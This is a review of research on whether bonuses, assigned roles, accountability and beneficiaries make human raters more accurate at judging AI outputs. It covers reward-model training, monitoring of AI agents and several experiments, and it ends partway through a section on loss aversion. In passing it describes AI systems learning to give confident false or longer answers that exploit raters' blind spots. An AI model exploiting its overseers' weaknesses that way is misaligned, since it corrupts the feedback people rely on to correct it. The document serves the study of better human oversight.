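# How role, accountability and motivation affect people's accuracy in judging AI outputs

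## What raters of AI outputs do and how their accuracy is measured

Raters of AI outputs judge whether something an AI system has produced is correct, good or safe. Developers use these judgments to train, test and supervise AI systems. Raters make many mistakes, and researchers in AI safety, psychology and human-computer interaction have looked for ways to reduce them. Some approaches keep the rater's training and tools the same but change whether a correct rating earns extra pay, whether the rater has the title of expert, whether someone will ask them to explain the rating, and whether anyone will rely on it.

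### Who the raters are and where the ratings go

In a common form of training, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the one they think is better. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. They then train the AI system to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters consistently prefer confident false answers to hedged true ones, the system learns to give confident false answers.

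Much of this work goes to online workers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect such data, describes the raters in a 2022 study from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The researchers mainly hired US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and later freelancers on the site Upwork. They looked for the most prolific workers and did not directly measure label quality to filter them. Over 70% of the raters had an undergraduate or master's degree. Anthropic was still using crowd workers in 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies, reproduces a clause from the document Anthropic published that year with Claude Opus 4.8, which lists the workers' tasks as choosing between outputs, evaluating safety and trying to provoke bad behaviour.

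Ratings also produce test scores. If raters check a thousand sentences from a chatbot and mark 900 as accurate, its factuality score is 90%. Any false sentence the raters marked as accurate makes that score too high.

The third use of raters is to approve actions. The *Cognitive Science* agenda, a list of research problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers AI agents that work largely on their own while automated filters watch for suspicious activity. The institute expects that a person will eventually need to confirm any action with significant downsides that such a filter prompts. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports that the person who oversees an AI system in a workplace is typically a domain expert or someone trained in detecting AI failures. These overseers are a different population from Mechanical Turk workers, and pay or a title may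 not affect both groups in the same way.

### Rating alone, rating with an assistant, deciding with advice

Experiments on people and AI put their participants in three different situations, and a result from one need not hold in another.

A person who rates alone sees an AI output and judges whether it is right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment of this kind at Google DeepMind. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users, and asked 475 people from the recruitment site Prolific to judge whether the sentences were factually accurate. The participants could search the web but had no AI tool.

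In further experiments, the same researchers gave raters an AI assistant that had already looked into the sentence. Depending on the condition, the assistant showed search results, quotations, its reasoning, a verdict, or a mixture of these. Raters therefore saw two AI outputs, the sentence and the assistant's report on it, and either could be wrong.

People who make decisions with AI advice have their own problem to solve, and the AI suggests an answer. Jain and colleagues point out, in contrast to their own work, that much of the research on these decisions uses benchmark tasks such as predicting someone's income, predicting whether an offender will reoffend, or spotting fake reviews. This research also includes older experiments on automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated aid without checking it).

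The same person can both use an AI tool and oversee it in one working day. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who uses software to look for bleeding in brain scans. She is a user when she reads the scan with its help, and an overseer when she overrides a false alarm and reports the pattern to others. Still, deciding with AI advice differs from rating AI outputs in ways that probably matter for motivation. Someone deciding with advice is responsible for the decision and often has a view before the AI offers one. A rater's label usually becomes one of many in a large dataset, and the rater seldom learns how it was used.

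### Gold labels and accuracy

Researchers score ratings against an answer they treat as true, called the gold label. A rater's accuracy is the share of their ratings that match the gold labels. Jain and colleagues took their gold labels from a separate pool of people specially trained in fact-checking. Three of them rated each sentence, and the majority rating became the gold label. When scoring the Prolific participants, the researchers counted "Unsupported" and "Disputed" ratings as "Inaccurate". They counted "Can't confidently assess" as an incorrect rating.

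On this scoring, individual participants were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of the participants who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker working alone was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it scored only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the human raters. A rater's accuracy can change a great deal depending on the items being rated.

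The gap between 75.1% and 80.6% is also relevant to motivation. A majority vote corrects slips that only one rater makes, but not errors that most raters share. An incentive that only reduces careless slips could therefore noticeably improve individual ratings but improve the pooled label less.

Gold labels can also be wrong. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of theirs by hand and found them very accurate, but checking labels gets harder as the questions get harder. Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) points out that experimenters must already know the right answers to measure how good human judges are, but judges are most needed on questions nobody can yet answer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that errors in research carried out by AI agents can go undetected, because many research tasks have no clear evaluation criteria and human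 judgment of them is systematically flawed. Experimenters could not reliably award an accuracy bonus on such tasks.

### Why accuracy alone is not enough

Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, 85 correct and 15 wrong. One rater accepts them all. Another checks them, catches 9 of the 15 errors, and wrongly rejects 9 correct answers. Both raters judge 85 answers correctly, but two other measures distinguish them. The error detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rater marks as wrong, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the rater marks as wrong. The table also shows the average results for a rater who rejects 60% of the answers at random without reading them.

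| Rater | Errors caught (of 15) | Correct answers rejected (of 85) | Error detection rate | False rejection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| Checks, with mistakes | 9 | 9 | 60% | 10.6% | 85% |
| Rejects 60% at random | 9 | 51 | 60% | 60% | 43% |

If *c* is the share of answers that are correct, *D* the error detection rate and *F* the false rejection rate, then

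accuracy = *c*(1 − *F*) + (1 − *c*)*D*.

Compared with accepting every answer, catching an error adds one correct rating and rejecting a correct answer removes one, so rejecting answers improves accuracy only if more than half of the rejections are right. The checking rater made 18 rejections, 9 of them right, and so had the same accuracy as the idle rater.

Suppose a bonus turned the idle rater into the checking one. A study that reported only accuracy would show no effect, although the rater's behaviour had changed completely. Whether the change is welcome depends on what the outputs are for. If they are proposed actions that could do serious damage, catching 9 of 15 bad ones is probably worth 9 needless refusals. If they are training examples, the developer has replaced 9 undeserved rewards with 9 undeserved penalties, and it isn't obvious that the system will learn anything better. Reporting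 only error detection would be the opposite mistake, because the random rater would score as well as the one who checks.

A rater's accuracy also depends on the share of outputs that are wrong. With the same two rates, the checking rater would score about 75% on a set where half the answers are wrong, compared with 50% for accepting everything. On a set where only 2 answers in 100 are wrong, the same rater would score about 89%, compared with 98% for accepting everything. The second case resembles the monitoring of AI agents, where the UK AI Security Institute expects auditors to see data that is nearly all fine and therefore worries about their attention. Rewarding raw accuracy would work poorly there, because a rater could earn the reward by approving everything.

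### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer or advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. When a person rates alone, every missed error is a case of overreliance and every false rejection is a case of underreliance. When the rater has an assistant, the terms usually refer to the assistant's verdict rather than the output being rated, so a false rejection can be a case of overreliance. This happens when the assistant wrongly calls a true sentence false and the rater goes along with it.

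Jain and colleagues measured underreliance and overreliance by splitting their results according to whether the assistant's verdict was right. Underreliance was how often raters were still wrong when the assistant was right. Overreliance was whether raters did worse than unassisted raters on sentences the assistant got wrong. On the 280 hard sentences, raters who saw only search results and quotations did better than unassisted raters when the assistant was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts reached 86% when it was right, but fell significantly below unassisted raters when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy did not significantly improve because a large gain and a large loss again offset each other.

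The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the method. An assistant can reach a wrong verdict from good evidence, and a rater who uses that evidence well is not over-relying on the assistant.

### Knowledge, effort and readiness to reject

An intervention can make a rater more accurate by changing what the rater knows, how hard the rater checks, or how much doubt the rater needs before saying "wrong". This division draws mostly on Gaube and colleagues, who treat oversight as a signal detection task in which a person gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify stepping in. Poor training or poor motivation can cause the person to miss cues. The perceived downsides of errors and of interventions affect how the person interprets the cues. Willingness to act, which includes tolerance for risk and a sense of responsibility, then affects whether the person steps in.

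The error measures help to distinguish greater willingness to reject answers from greater knowledge or effort. A rater who only becomes more willing to reject will catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. With more knowledge, or more effort well spent, a rater should catch more errors without rejecting more correct answers, and may reject fewer. Knowledge and effort are hard to tell apart from these two rates alone, which is one reason to record how long raters take and what they look up.

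Four influences on the rater recur in the research:

- An accuracy bonus is extra pay that depends on ratings matching the gold label.
- An assigned role is a position, such as expert or adviser, that raters hear they hold, with no change in their training or tools.
- Accountability is the rater's expectation of having to explain or answer for a rating to someone.
- A beneficiary is a person who relies on the rating or whom it affects, and whose existence the rater may or may not know about.

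These four can change how hard raters try and how readily they reject an output, but none supplies knowledge directly. Someone who can't read a programming language still can't read it after being given the title "senior code reviewer" or offered a bonus. Trying harder sometimes helps raters gain knowledge. A participant in the DeepMind study who doubted a claim about lake algae could look it up, but a rater facing a long proof in an unfamiliar field may make no progress in an hour of trying. So the same incentive could work well on one task and fail on another, even if the raters were equally motivated.

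Raters without any motivation are also hard to find for comparison. Jain and colleagues paid by the hour, explained to every participant why checking AI outputs matters, and asked for quality over quantity, so their unassisted group had already received some encouragement. Ordinary workplaces may instead discourage careful checking. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs.

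### The UK AI Security Institute's questions about human error

The institute's agenda treats rater error as a problem in building AI systems that do what people intend. Models are trained on human judgments, and raters have limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Their mistakes can therefore be systematic and pass into the model. The agenda also assumes that the model has more knowledge of the task than its raters do. In one example, a model writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

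AI developers have helped fund research of this general kind. The institute's *The Alignment Project*, a fund launched in 2025, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Anthropic and Microsoft are among its backers, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. The fund covers many kinds of alignment research, so these sums reflect a broad concern with keeping AI systems under control, which includes rater error.

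The agenda lists eight questions under "systematic human error". Three are about combining people's judgments: whether to give confident raters more weight, whether to pool ratings, and whether to let raters discuss a case first. Three are about getting help from AI: by questioning the model itself, by using weaker assistants, or by having a second copy of the model point out flaws. The other two are about time and whether surface features can show when an AI expert deserves trust, as tone and crispness sometimes do with human experts.

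The institute's list of eight items does not include pay, assigned roles, accountability or beneficiaries. This is a little surprising, because the institute describes the overall problem as one of mechanism design, which in economics is largely the study of incentives. The omission goes back at least to Irving and Askell, whose paper inspired the list. Their seven questions ask how skilled human judges are, how to select them and how to train them. They mention peer review and tournaments as possible training methods, which are close to accountability and reward, but they don't address either topic directly. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, with authors from the institute, does ask what human feedback really measures, and notes that people often stop searching once an option seems good enough. It uses the word accountability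 only in relation to social exchange, in a question about how dealing with AI changes human values.

The question about time is the most closely related to the four influences. The institute asks whether more time to reflect would help, given that slower raters produce less data, and whether people can learn how long to spend on each choice. It notes that the best policy is to decide quickly on both very easy and very hard cases. These questions concern effort, but they don't address what would lead a rater to make that effort.

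## Why a rater may accept an AI answer without checking it

A rater can accept an AI answer unchecked without being careless, because checking takes time and thought, and usually changes nothing if the AI is usually right. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) presents a small economic model of this trade-off and an experiment with 180 people. Both concern people who choose a label with AI advice, so applying them to raters of AI outputs takes some extra argument.

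### When accepting pays better than working

The model builds on *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), in which Bansal, Nushi and colleagues described a person who sees an AI recommendation and either accepts it or solves the task alone. Holstein and colleagues assign a reward γ to a correct final decision and a penalty β to a wrong one. They also subtract λ for the effort of solving the task, whether or not the answer is right.

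| Choice | Decision is correct | Decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | γ | −β |
| Solve the task alone | γ − λ | −β − λ |

Let P_AI be the probability that the AI is right, and P_H the probability that the person would be right alone. On average, accepting is worth P_AI γ − (1 − P_AI)β, and solving is worth P_H γ − (1 − P_H)β − λ. A person who wants the larger amount accepts when the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

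P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a correct answer earns 6p (γ = 0.06), a wrong one costs nothing (β = 0), and solving takes effort that the person values at 1p (λ = 0.01). Someone who would be right 85% of the time alone should accept the AI's answer once it is 68% likely to be right. If the AI is right 70% of the time, accepting earns 4.2p on average. Solving earns 5.1p, or 4.1p after subtracting the effort. Someone who knows all the probabilities and reasons correctly would therefore overrely on the AI, giving up 15 percentage points of accuracy to come out 0.1p ahead.

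Doubling the reward to 12p raises the threshold to 77%. Keeping the 6p reward and adding a 6p penalty for wrong answers would have the same effect, because only the sum of the reward and penalty matters. Closing the gap this way soon gets expensive, since raising the threshold to 84% would take a reward of £1 per answer.

Holstein and colleagues propose a separate bonus θ for correct answers that the person reaches alone. The rule becomes

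P_AI ≥ P_H + (θP_H − λ)/(γ + β),

and the gap disappears when θ = λ/P_H, or about 1.2p in the example. The bonus has to be slightly larger than the effort cost because the person makes the effort every time but collects only when right. If it is much larger, the error reverses, and people solve tasks that they should have left to the AI.

Many raters earn an hourly wage that doesn't depend on accuracy. If γ and β included only money, both would be close to zero, λ/(γ + β) would be very large, and these raters would accept anything. But they do check some answers, so γ and β must also include other things, such as pride in the work or fear of losing the job. A title or a person waiting for the result could therefore change a rater's behaviour by changing γ or β, without any change in pay.

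### When the AI is more accurate than the rater

Now suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the rater 85%. Under the rule, the rater should accept the AI's answer even if checking takes no effort. A higher reward doesn't change this, because it only raises the threshold towards P_H, the rater's own accuracy, and never past it. Paying for accuracy therefore rewards the rater for copying the AI, which gives a score of 95%. But copying catches none of the AI's errors, so the payment is wasted if the developer hired the rater to find them.

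The model slightly overstates the problem, because solving a task in it means setting the AI's answer aside. A rater can also keep the answer and look for mistakes in it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models this kind of work. The AI is wrong with probability p, and a person who puts in effort e catches and corrects a mistake with probability q(e). The person never makes a correct answer wrong, so final accuracy is 1 − p(1 − q(e)). Checking always improves accuracy in this model, but only by p × q(e), which shrinks as the AI gets better.

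Suppose checking an answer takes effort that a rater values at 1p, and catches 80% of mistakes. If the AI is wrong once in 10 answers, checking raises the chance of a correct final answer by 8 percentage points, so the reward for a correct answer must be at least 12.5p to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong once in 100 answers, the reward must be at least £1.25, and nearly all of that money pays for answers the AI got right by itself. Yin and colleagues prove that with a fixed payment per correct answer, the expected payment must grow at least in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate. More elaborate payment rules might need less, but the payment still grows without limit as AI errors become rare. This result covers ordinary spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with other workers. The proof assumes that payments can't be negative, so it doesn't show what heavy fines could do.

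Yin and colleagues generalise the "human-AI contracting paradox", a result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises Bastani and Cachon's research for managers. Given the cost of oversight, a firm might sensibly delay adopting a better AI, let the AI run unchecked and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people attentive. Oversight is cheaper if the AI has predictable weaknesses, because people then know where to look.

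Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors. In a small share of tasks, the employer deliberately shows a wrong AI answer and pays a bonus to anyone who corrects it. If 5% of tasks have planted errors, a 25p bonus is enough to cover the same 1p check, since the person has a 4% chance of earning it on any given task. The bonus costs the employer an average of 1p per task, however good the AI becomes.

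Paying people a bonus for catching planted errors works only if they can't tell those errors from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers slightly, or reusing old mistakes that people have already corrected. In their model, the person must also supply the correct answer. Raters who only mark outputs as right or wrong could collect every bonus by marking everything as wrong, so there would also have to be a penalty for rejecting a correct output.

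### An experiment with three payment schemes

Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 US residents on Prolific and paid each of three groups of 60 under a different scheme. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's label and its confidence. They could accept the label or classify the photograph themselves on a separate screen that no longer showed the label. People usually did better than the AI on ten of the photographs, worse on another ten, and about as well on the remaining ten.

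Everyone received £1 for taking part and could earn up to £1.80 more. In the baseline group, each correct answer earned 6p. In the fixed-bonus group, a correct answer earned 3p, plus another 3p if the participant had chosen to solve the image. In the targeted-bonus group, a correct answer also earned 3p, but the bonus was 6p and applied only to the 15 images where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

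| Result | Baseline | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images completed, of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| AI label accepted, all images | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| AI label accepted where people beat the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
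| AI label accepted where the AI beats people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer AI labels. The overall rates make the change look somewhat larger than it was, because the study's weighting gave extra influence to people who never accepted a label. This is why the fixed-bonus group's overall rate of 13.0% is lower than its rate on any of the three kinds of image. A plain average over the three kinds gives roughly 48% for the baseline, 21% for the fixed bonus and 33% for the targeted bonus. Reduced overreliance accounts for less than half of this drop. On the images where people beat the AI, the baseline group already accepted only 22.1% of labels, and the bonuses lowered that by 7 to 9 percentage points.

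Accuracy changed little. The paper reports that the fixed bonus significantly lowered it and the targeted bonus significantly raised it, but the statistics behind this look wrong. The differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people per group, that should give a *t* statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 0.5, and values below 2 are usually treated as noise. The paper reports 6.0 and 5.0, which would result if the test had counted each participant's statistical weight as a number of separate people. The paper's most interesting result, a gain of about 7 points from the targeted bonus on images where people outperformed the AI, is doubtful for the same reason, since the ordinary calculation would give a *t* statistic of about 1.4. The fall in acceptance is large enough that it would still be clearly significant after this correction.

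Speed also matters if an employer wants many correct labels. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives roughly 16 correct answers per person in the baseline group, 17 with the fixed bonus and 15 with the targeted one. Participants with the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental load.

### Collecting the bonus by copying

Participants who chose to solve an image themselves could avoid the work, because they had already seen the AI's label and could simply select it on the next screen. In the fixed-bonus group, 45.4% of answers fitted this pattern, compared with 17.3% in the baseline group. Holstein and colleagues call this gaming, and some participants said they did it for the money. One wrote, "I would tend to solve the task myself in order to receive the bonus", even when the AI was right.

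The 45.4% is best read as an upper limit on acceptance without checking, because it includes people who worked out the image themselves and agreed with the AI. A group that solved more images would include more of these people.

The fixed bonus also gave people little reason to stop copying. A correct copied label earned 6p (3p plus the 3p bonus), the same as in the baseline group, and an honest correct answer earned 6p in both groups. The scheme penalised people for openly accepting a label, but it didn't make real work pay any better relative to copying.

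The bonus may also have been the wrong size. The researchers set it assuming that solving an image takes 20 seconds, but the fixed-bonus group spent about 11 seconds per image, even though they chose to solve most of them. Either solving was easier than expected or much of it was copying.

On images where the AI is more accurate than people, the targeted-bonus group accepted fewer of the AI's labels than the baseline group but was still more accurate. Copying the AI's label, or at least being influenced by it, probably also explains this odd result, because someone who has seen the label and then looks hard at the image can use both. A low acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that people judged independently.

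Asking for a person's answer before showing the AI's only partly solves this problem for raters. A developer can hide an AI assistant's verdict until the rater has committed to one, but can't hide the output the rater has to judge.

### If people misjudge the AI or themselves

The model assumes that people know how likely the AI is to be right. Participants in the experiment could see the AI's confidence, which had been adjusted to match its accuracy (calibrated). AI systems are often not calibrated. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports an experiment in which people had trouble noticing that an AI's confidence was wrong. They followed an overconfident AI too often and an underconfident one too rarely. In the earlier example, a person would accept an answer from an AI that showed 80% confidence, because that is above the 68% threshold, but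 would lose money by doing so if the AI was right only 60% of the time.

People also need to know how accurate they are themselves, and here the evidence points the other way. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) asked 1,501 people on Prolific to check 30 factual statements each. For each statement, participants saw a calibrated estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of how likely it was to be true. They earned 35 cents per correct answer and a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. They saw the right answer after every statement.

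Participants' effort followed the pattern the model predicts. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI put the chance that it was true at 100% than when it put the chance at 50%. Yet they followed the AI too rarely. When it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, participants would have done better by following it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to participants overrating their own information. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true.

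In Holstein's model, overconfidence inflates P_H, the person's estimate of their own accuracy. Someone who is right 85% of the time but believes it is 95% will accept an AI answer only when they are at least 78% sure of it, instead of 68%. Overconfidence therefore partly offsets the effect of effort, which lowers this threshold. But this doesn't usefully help them catch errors, because they may reject good answers after only a brief look.

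When the AI was unsure and gave even odds, participants did add something, as they were right 62% of the time. The best design Agarwal and colleagues found therefore let the AI decide alone when it was confident and gave people the other cases. It reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 72.3% when people decided every case with the AI's help. This design makes sense if the aim is the highest average accuracy, but it means nobody checks for mistakes the AI makes confidently. The researchers also estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best mix of people and AI would barely beat the AI alone.

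A better AI seems to discourage effort more in some settings than in others. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, some of them with AI recommendations. According to Agarwal and colleagues, more precise AI advice cut effort by nearly 40%, and overall accuracy was higher with less precise advice. In their own fact-checking task, showing the AI's estimates reduced effort by only about 10%, and accuracy rose.

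Holstein's model treats effort as a fixed amount, λ, that makes the person right with probability P_H. Yin and colleagues' model is more realistic because it lets people choose how much effort to make, with each additional bit catching fewer errors than the last. Neither model helps much if effort doesn't improve accuracy. Jain and colleagues found that an accuracy bonus didn't raise their fact-checkers' overall accuracy, possibly because the raters were already nearly as accurate as effort could make them.

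### From choosing a label to rating a long answer

A rater can sort a photograph in a few seconds and compare the result with the AI's answer. A rater given a two-page chatbot answer doesn't normally write their own version, so they have to decide how much of the answer to check. If it makes 20 claims and one is false, checking five at random gives a 25% chance of finding the false one, and checking all 20 might take most of an hour. Longer answers take more effort to check, but the payment for a rating often stays the same.

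In a long proof or computer program, a mistake may become visible only once the rater understands all of it. Early checking may therefore reveal little, which is the reverse of the diminishing returns that Yin and colleagues assume. A rater who expects to run out of time before understanding the whole has good reason not to start checking.

Raters who compare two answers usually have no AI verdict to accept, but they can take other shortcuts, such as picking the longer answer or the one that sounds more certain. The model's inequality should still apply, with the accuracy of the shortcut in place of P_AI. If the longer answer is better 70% of the time, a rater with the costs in the first example would pick the longer answer. Many raters would take the same shortcut, and the reward model would learn to favour longer answers.

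The model also predicts that people will check more if checking becomes easier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) offers some evidence against relying on this. It reports three user studies in which people verified the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries, participants missed small errors that had important effects. With a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

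Those participants also had their own ideas of what counted as a correct result, and changed them as they worked. Holstein and colleagues could pay by the image because each photograph had one correct label. For a long answer, the developer may have to define what counts as an error before paying raters based on whether they find one.

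## What accuracy bonuses and higher stakes have done

In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues directly tested whether money makes raters of AI outputs more accurate. They repeated three of the study's conditions with new participants and offered a bonus equal to the hourly rate to anyone who completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right.

### Paying fact-checkers at Google DeepMind

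The bonus results cover the 280 hard sentences from the main study. The researchers chose these by running their AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and keeping those where no more than 62% of the usable runs reached the same verdict. Different people took part in each condition. The conditions without a bonus averaged 72 people each, and each person rated about 36 sentences, including some outside the 280.

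| What raters saw | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence only | 67.3% | 68.9% | .302 |
| Search results and quotations as well | 73.3% | 72.4% | .749 |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts as well | 69.8% | slightly lower | .541 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the bonus had no effect, and researchers usually want it below .05. None of these results comes close, but they don't rule out a useful effect. Given the standard error that Jain and colleagues report, the true effect on unassisted raters could be anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 8. The two assisted comparisons are even weaker evidence, because the bonus versions ran a week after the versions without a bonus.

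The researchers then split the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right. On the sentences the AI got wrong, unassisted raters scored 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it (p = .049). These raters never saw the AI's verdict, so the bonus can't have made them less reliant on it. People also found these sentences harder to judge, and Jain and colleagues take the result as a sign that the bonus helped on hard items. By subtraction, accuracy on the other sentences must have fallen from 71.3% to about 70% with the bonus.

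A gain of nearly 6 points on the hardest sentences would be valuable, since a human check is most useful there. But the analysis of the bonus includes eight p-values. With eight independent comparisons and no real effects, there is about a one in three chance that at least one falls below .05. The usual correction for eight comparisons would require a p-value of about .006. The experiment is worth repeating, but the evidence is too weak to base a pay scheme on.

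There was also no sign that a bonus made raters more sceptical of a misleading assistant. Among the raters with a bonus, those who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unassisted raters on the sentences it got wrong. Jain and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that higher pay reduced overreliance. Participants in that work solved mazes with an AI's help. Anyone can check a route through a maze by tracing it, but checking a factual claim takes a search, judgment about sources, and often background knowledge.

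The 80% threshold may have weakened the incentive. Suppose a rater is right 67.3% of the time and all the sentences are equally hard. This rater has a 36% chance of being at least 80% correct after six ratings, which takes five correct answers, but only a 6% chance after 36 ratings. A rater who understood the odds would have stopped early, and a typical rater who kept going had little chance of earning the bonus, however carefully they worked. Payments with a quality threshold have worked on various laboratory tasks, according to a review from 2000 cited in the next study, but the threshold has to be achievable.

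### A bonus for teaching an AI to ask better questions

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people on Prolific to answer four difficult two-choice questions each. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first guess, questioned the chatbot GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. It had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

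The researchers varied two things independently. Half of the participants read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before questioning it. Half knew about a possible £6 bonus on top of a fixed payment of £18.16.

The researchers planned to show each participant's conversations to an AI system and have it imitate the participant's way of questioning on a new set of questions. The participant would get the £6 bonus if this raised the system's accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, so the bonus didn't depend on correct answers from the participant. Everyone was eligible, but only half of the participants knew that money was involved.

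Knowing about the money did not significantly affect accuracy or how far participants moved towards the chatbot's answer. Each half of the sample gave 384 answers, so the experiment would probably have missed any difference in accuracy smaller than about 6 points.

The bonus was also a weak incentive, because participants had to wait a month or two to find out whether they had earned it and had little idea how to do so. Nobody earned it, although one participant came very close. When the system imitated this person's unusually long conversations, its accuracy rose from 75% to 84.9%.

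The comparison group also had reasons to try hard. The instructions told everyone that an AI would learn from their strategies, and that successful participants would join a pool of "super-contributors" whom the researchers hoped to invite to more exclusive studies. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of adding £6 to these incentives. Because everyone received the same message, the experiment can't show whether the message itself made people more careful.

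Showing people both arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. It did seem to help when the chatbot was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned the analysis that found this. Across all conditions, participants were right 71% of the time after talking to the chatbot, so they would have done better by accepting its direct answers.

### Fifteen dollars for each correct answer

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues offered much higher pay. They recruited 106 freelancers on Upwork to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4. This is close to real rating work, because participants knew the AI's answer and had to find out whether it was right.

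The first 67 people received $17.50 per question whether or not they were right. The researchers thought this incentive was inadequate, so they offered the remaining 39 an extra $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions.

| Group | First wave, no accuracy bonus | Second wave, $15 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer only | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and research suggestions | 72% | 75% |

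The second row looks like an improvement, and Recchia and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have encouraged more thorough research. But they didn't assign people to the two waves at random, and they changed the instructions between waves. People in the first wave had to keep researching for the full 20 minutes even if they had already reached a conclusion, while people in the second wave could stop. The second wave's groups were small, with about 20 people each. The bonus coincided with no change in the group that saw only GPT-4's answer.

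The bonus paid participants little for improving on GPT-4's answers. A participant who accepted GPT-4's answer every time could expect about $506 of the possible $675. A participant whose research raised their accuracy from 75% to 85% could expect another $67.50, or $4.50 an hour for 15 hours of research. Most of the bonus money rewarded participants for answers that GPT-4 had already got right, as we would expect from the deferral rule in the previous section.

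The researchers also recruited ten people who saw no AI answers and used only web searches. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people in the main study, but two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than anyone in the main study. Someone who knew how to research the questions could therefore answer most of them correctly, but few people did. Ten people are too few to show whether seeing GPT-4's answers lowered scores in the main study.

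After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, including when it was wrong, and this also happened in the wave with the $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms several of them can become more convinced of the false conclusion. A bonus may lead people to do more of this kind of checking without improving their accuracy.

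### Taking money away for errors

People often dislike losing a sum of money more than they like gaining the same sum, which is called loss aversion. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) used loss aversion to put pressure on people making decisions with AI advice. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's prediction, and then confirmed or changed their judgment. The experiment therefore examined how people use AI advice, not how they rate AI outputs.

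The first experiment had 85 usable participants from Mechanical Turk. Forty received fixed pay. The other 45 worked under pressure, judging half of the 16 reviews at high stakes and half at low stakes. For the high-stakes reviews, they started with a potential bonus of $2 and lost 80 cents per error, so three errors left none of it. For the low-stakes reviews, they started with $1 and lost 10 cents per error. The task was so hard that people did no better than chance, and someone guessing on eight high-stakes reviews would have had only a 14% chance of keeping any of the $2. The researchers gave no feedback, so participants couldn't tell how they were doing. Everyone eventually received the same flat bonus, to guarantee a fair wage.

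The paper's subtitle was "Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making". Accuracy didn't improve: it was 49% under pressure and 48% with fixed pay. The claim rested on two narrower measures of how people used the advice:

- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep the right answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong.

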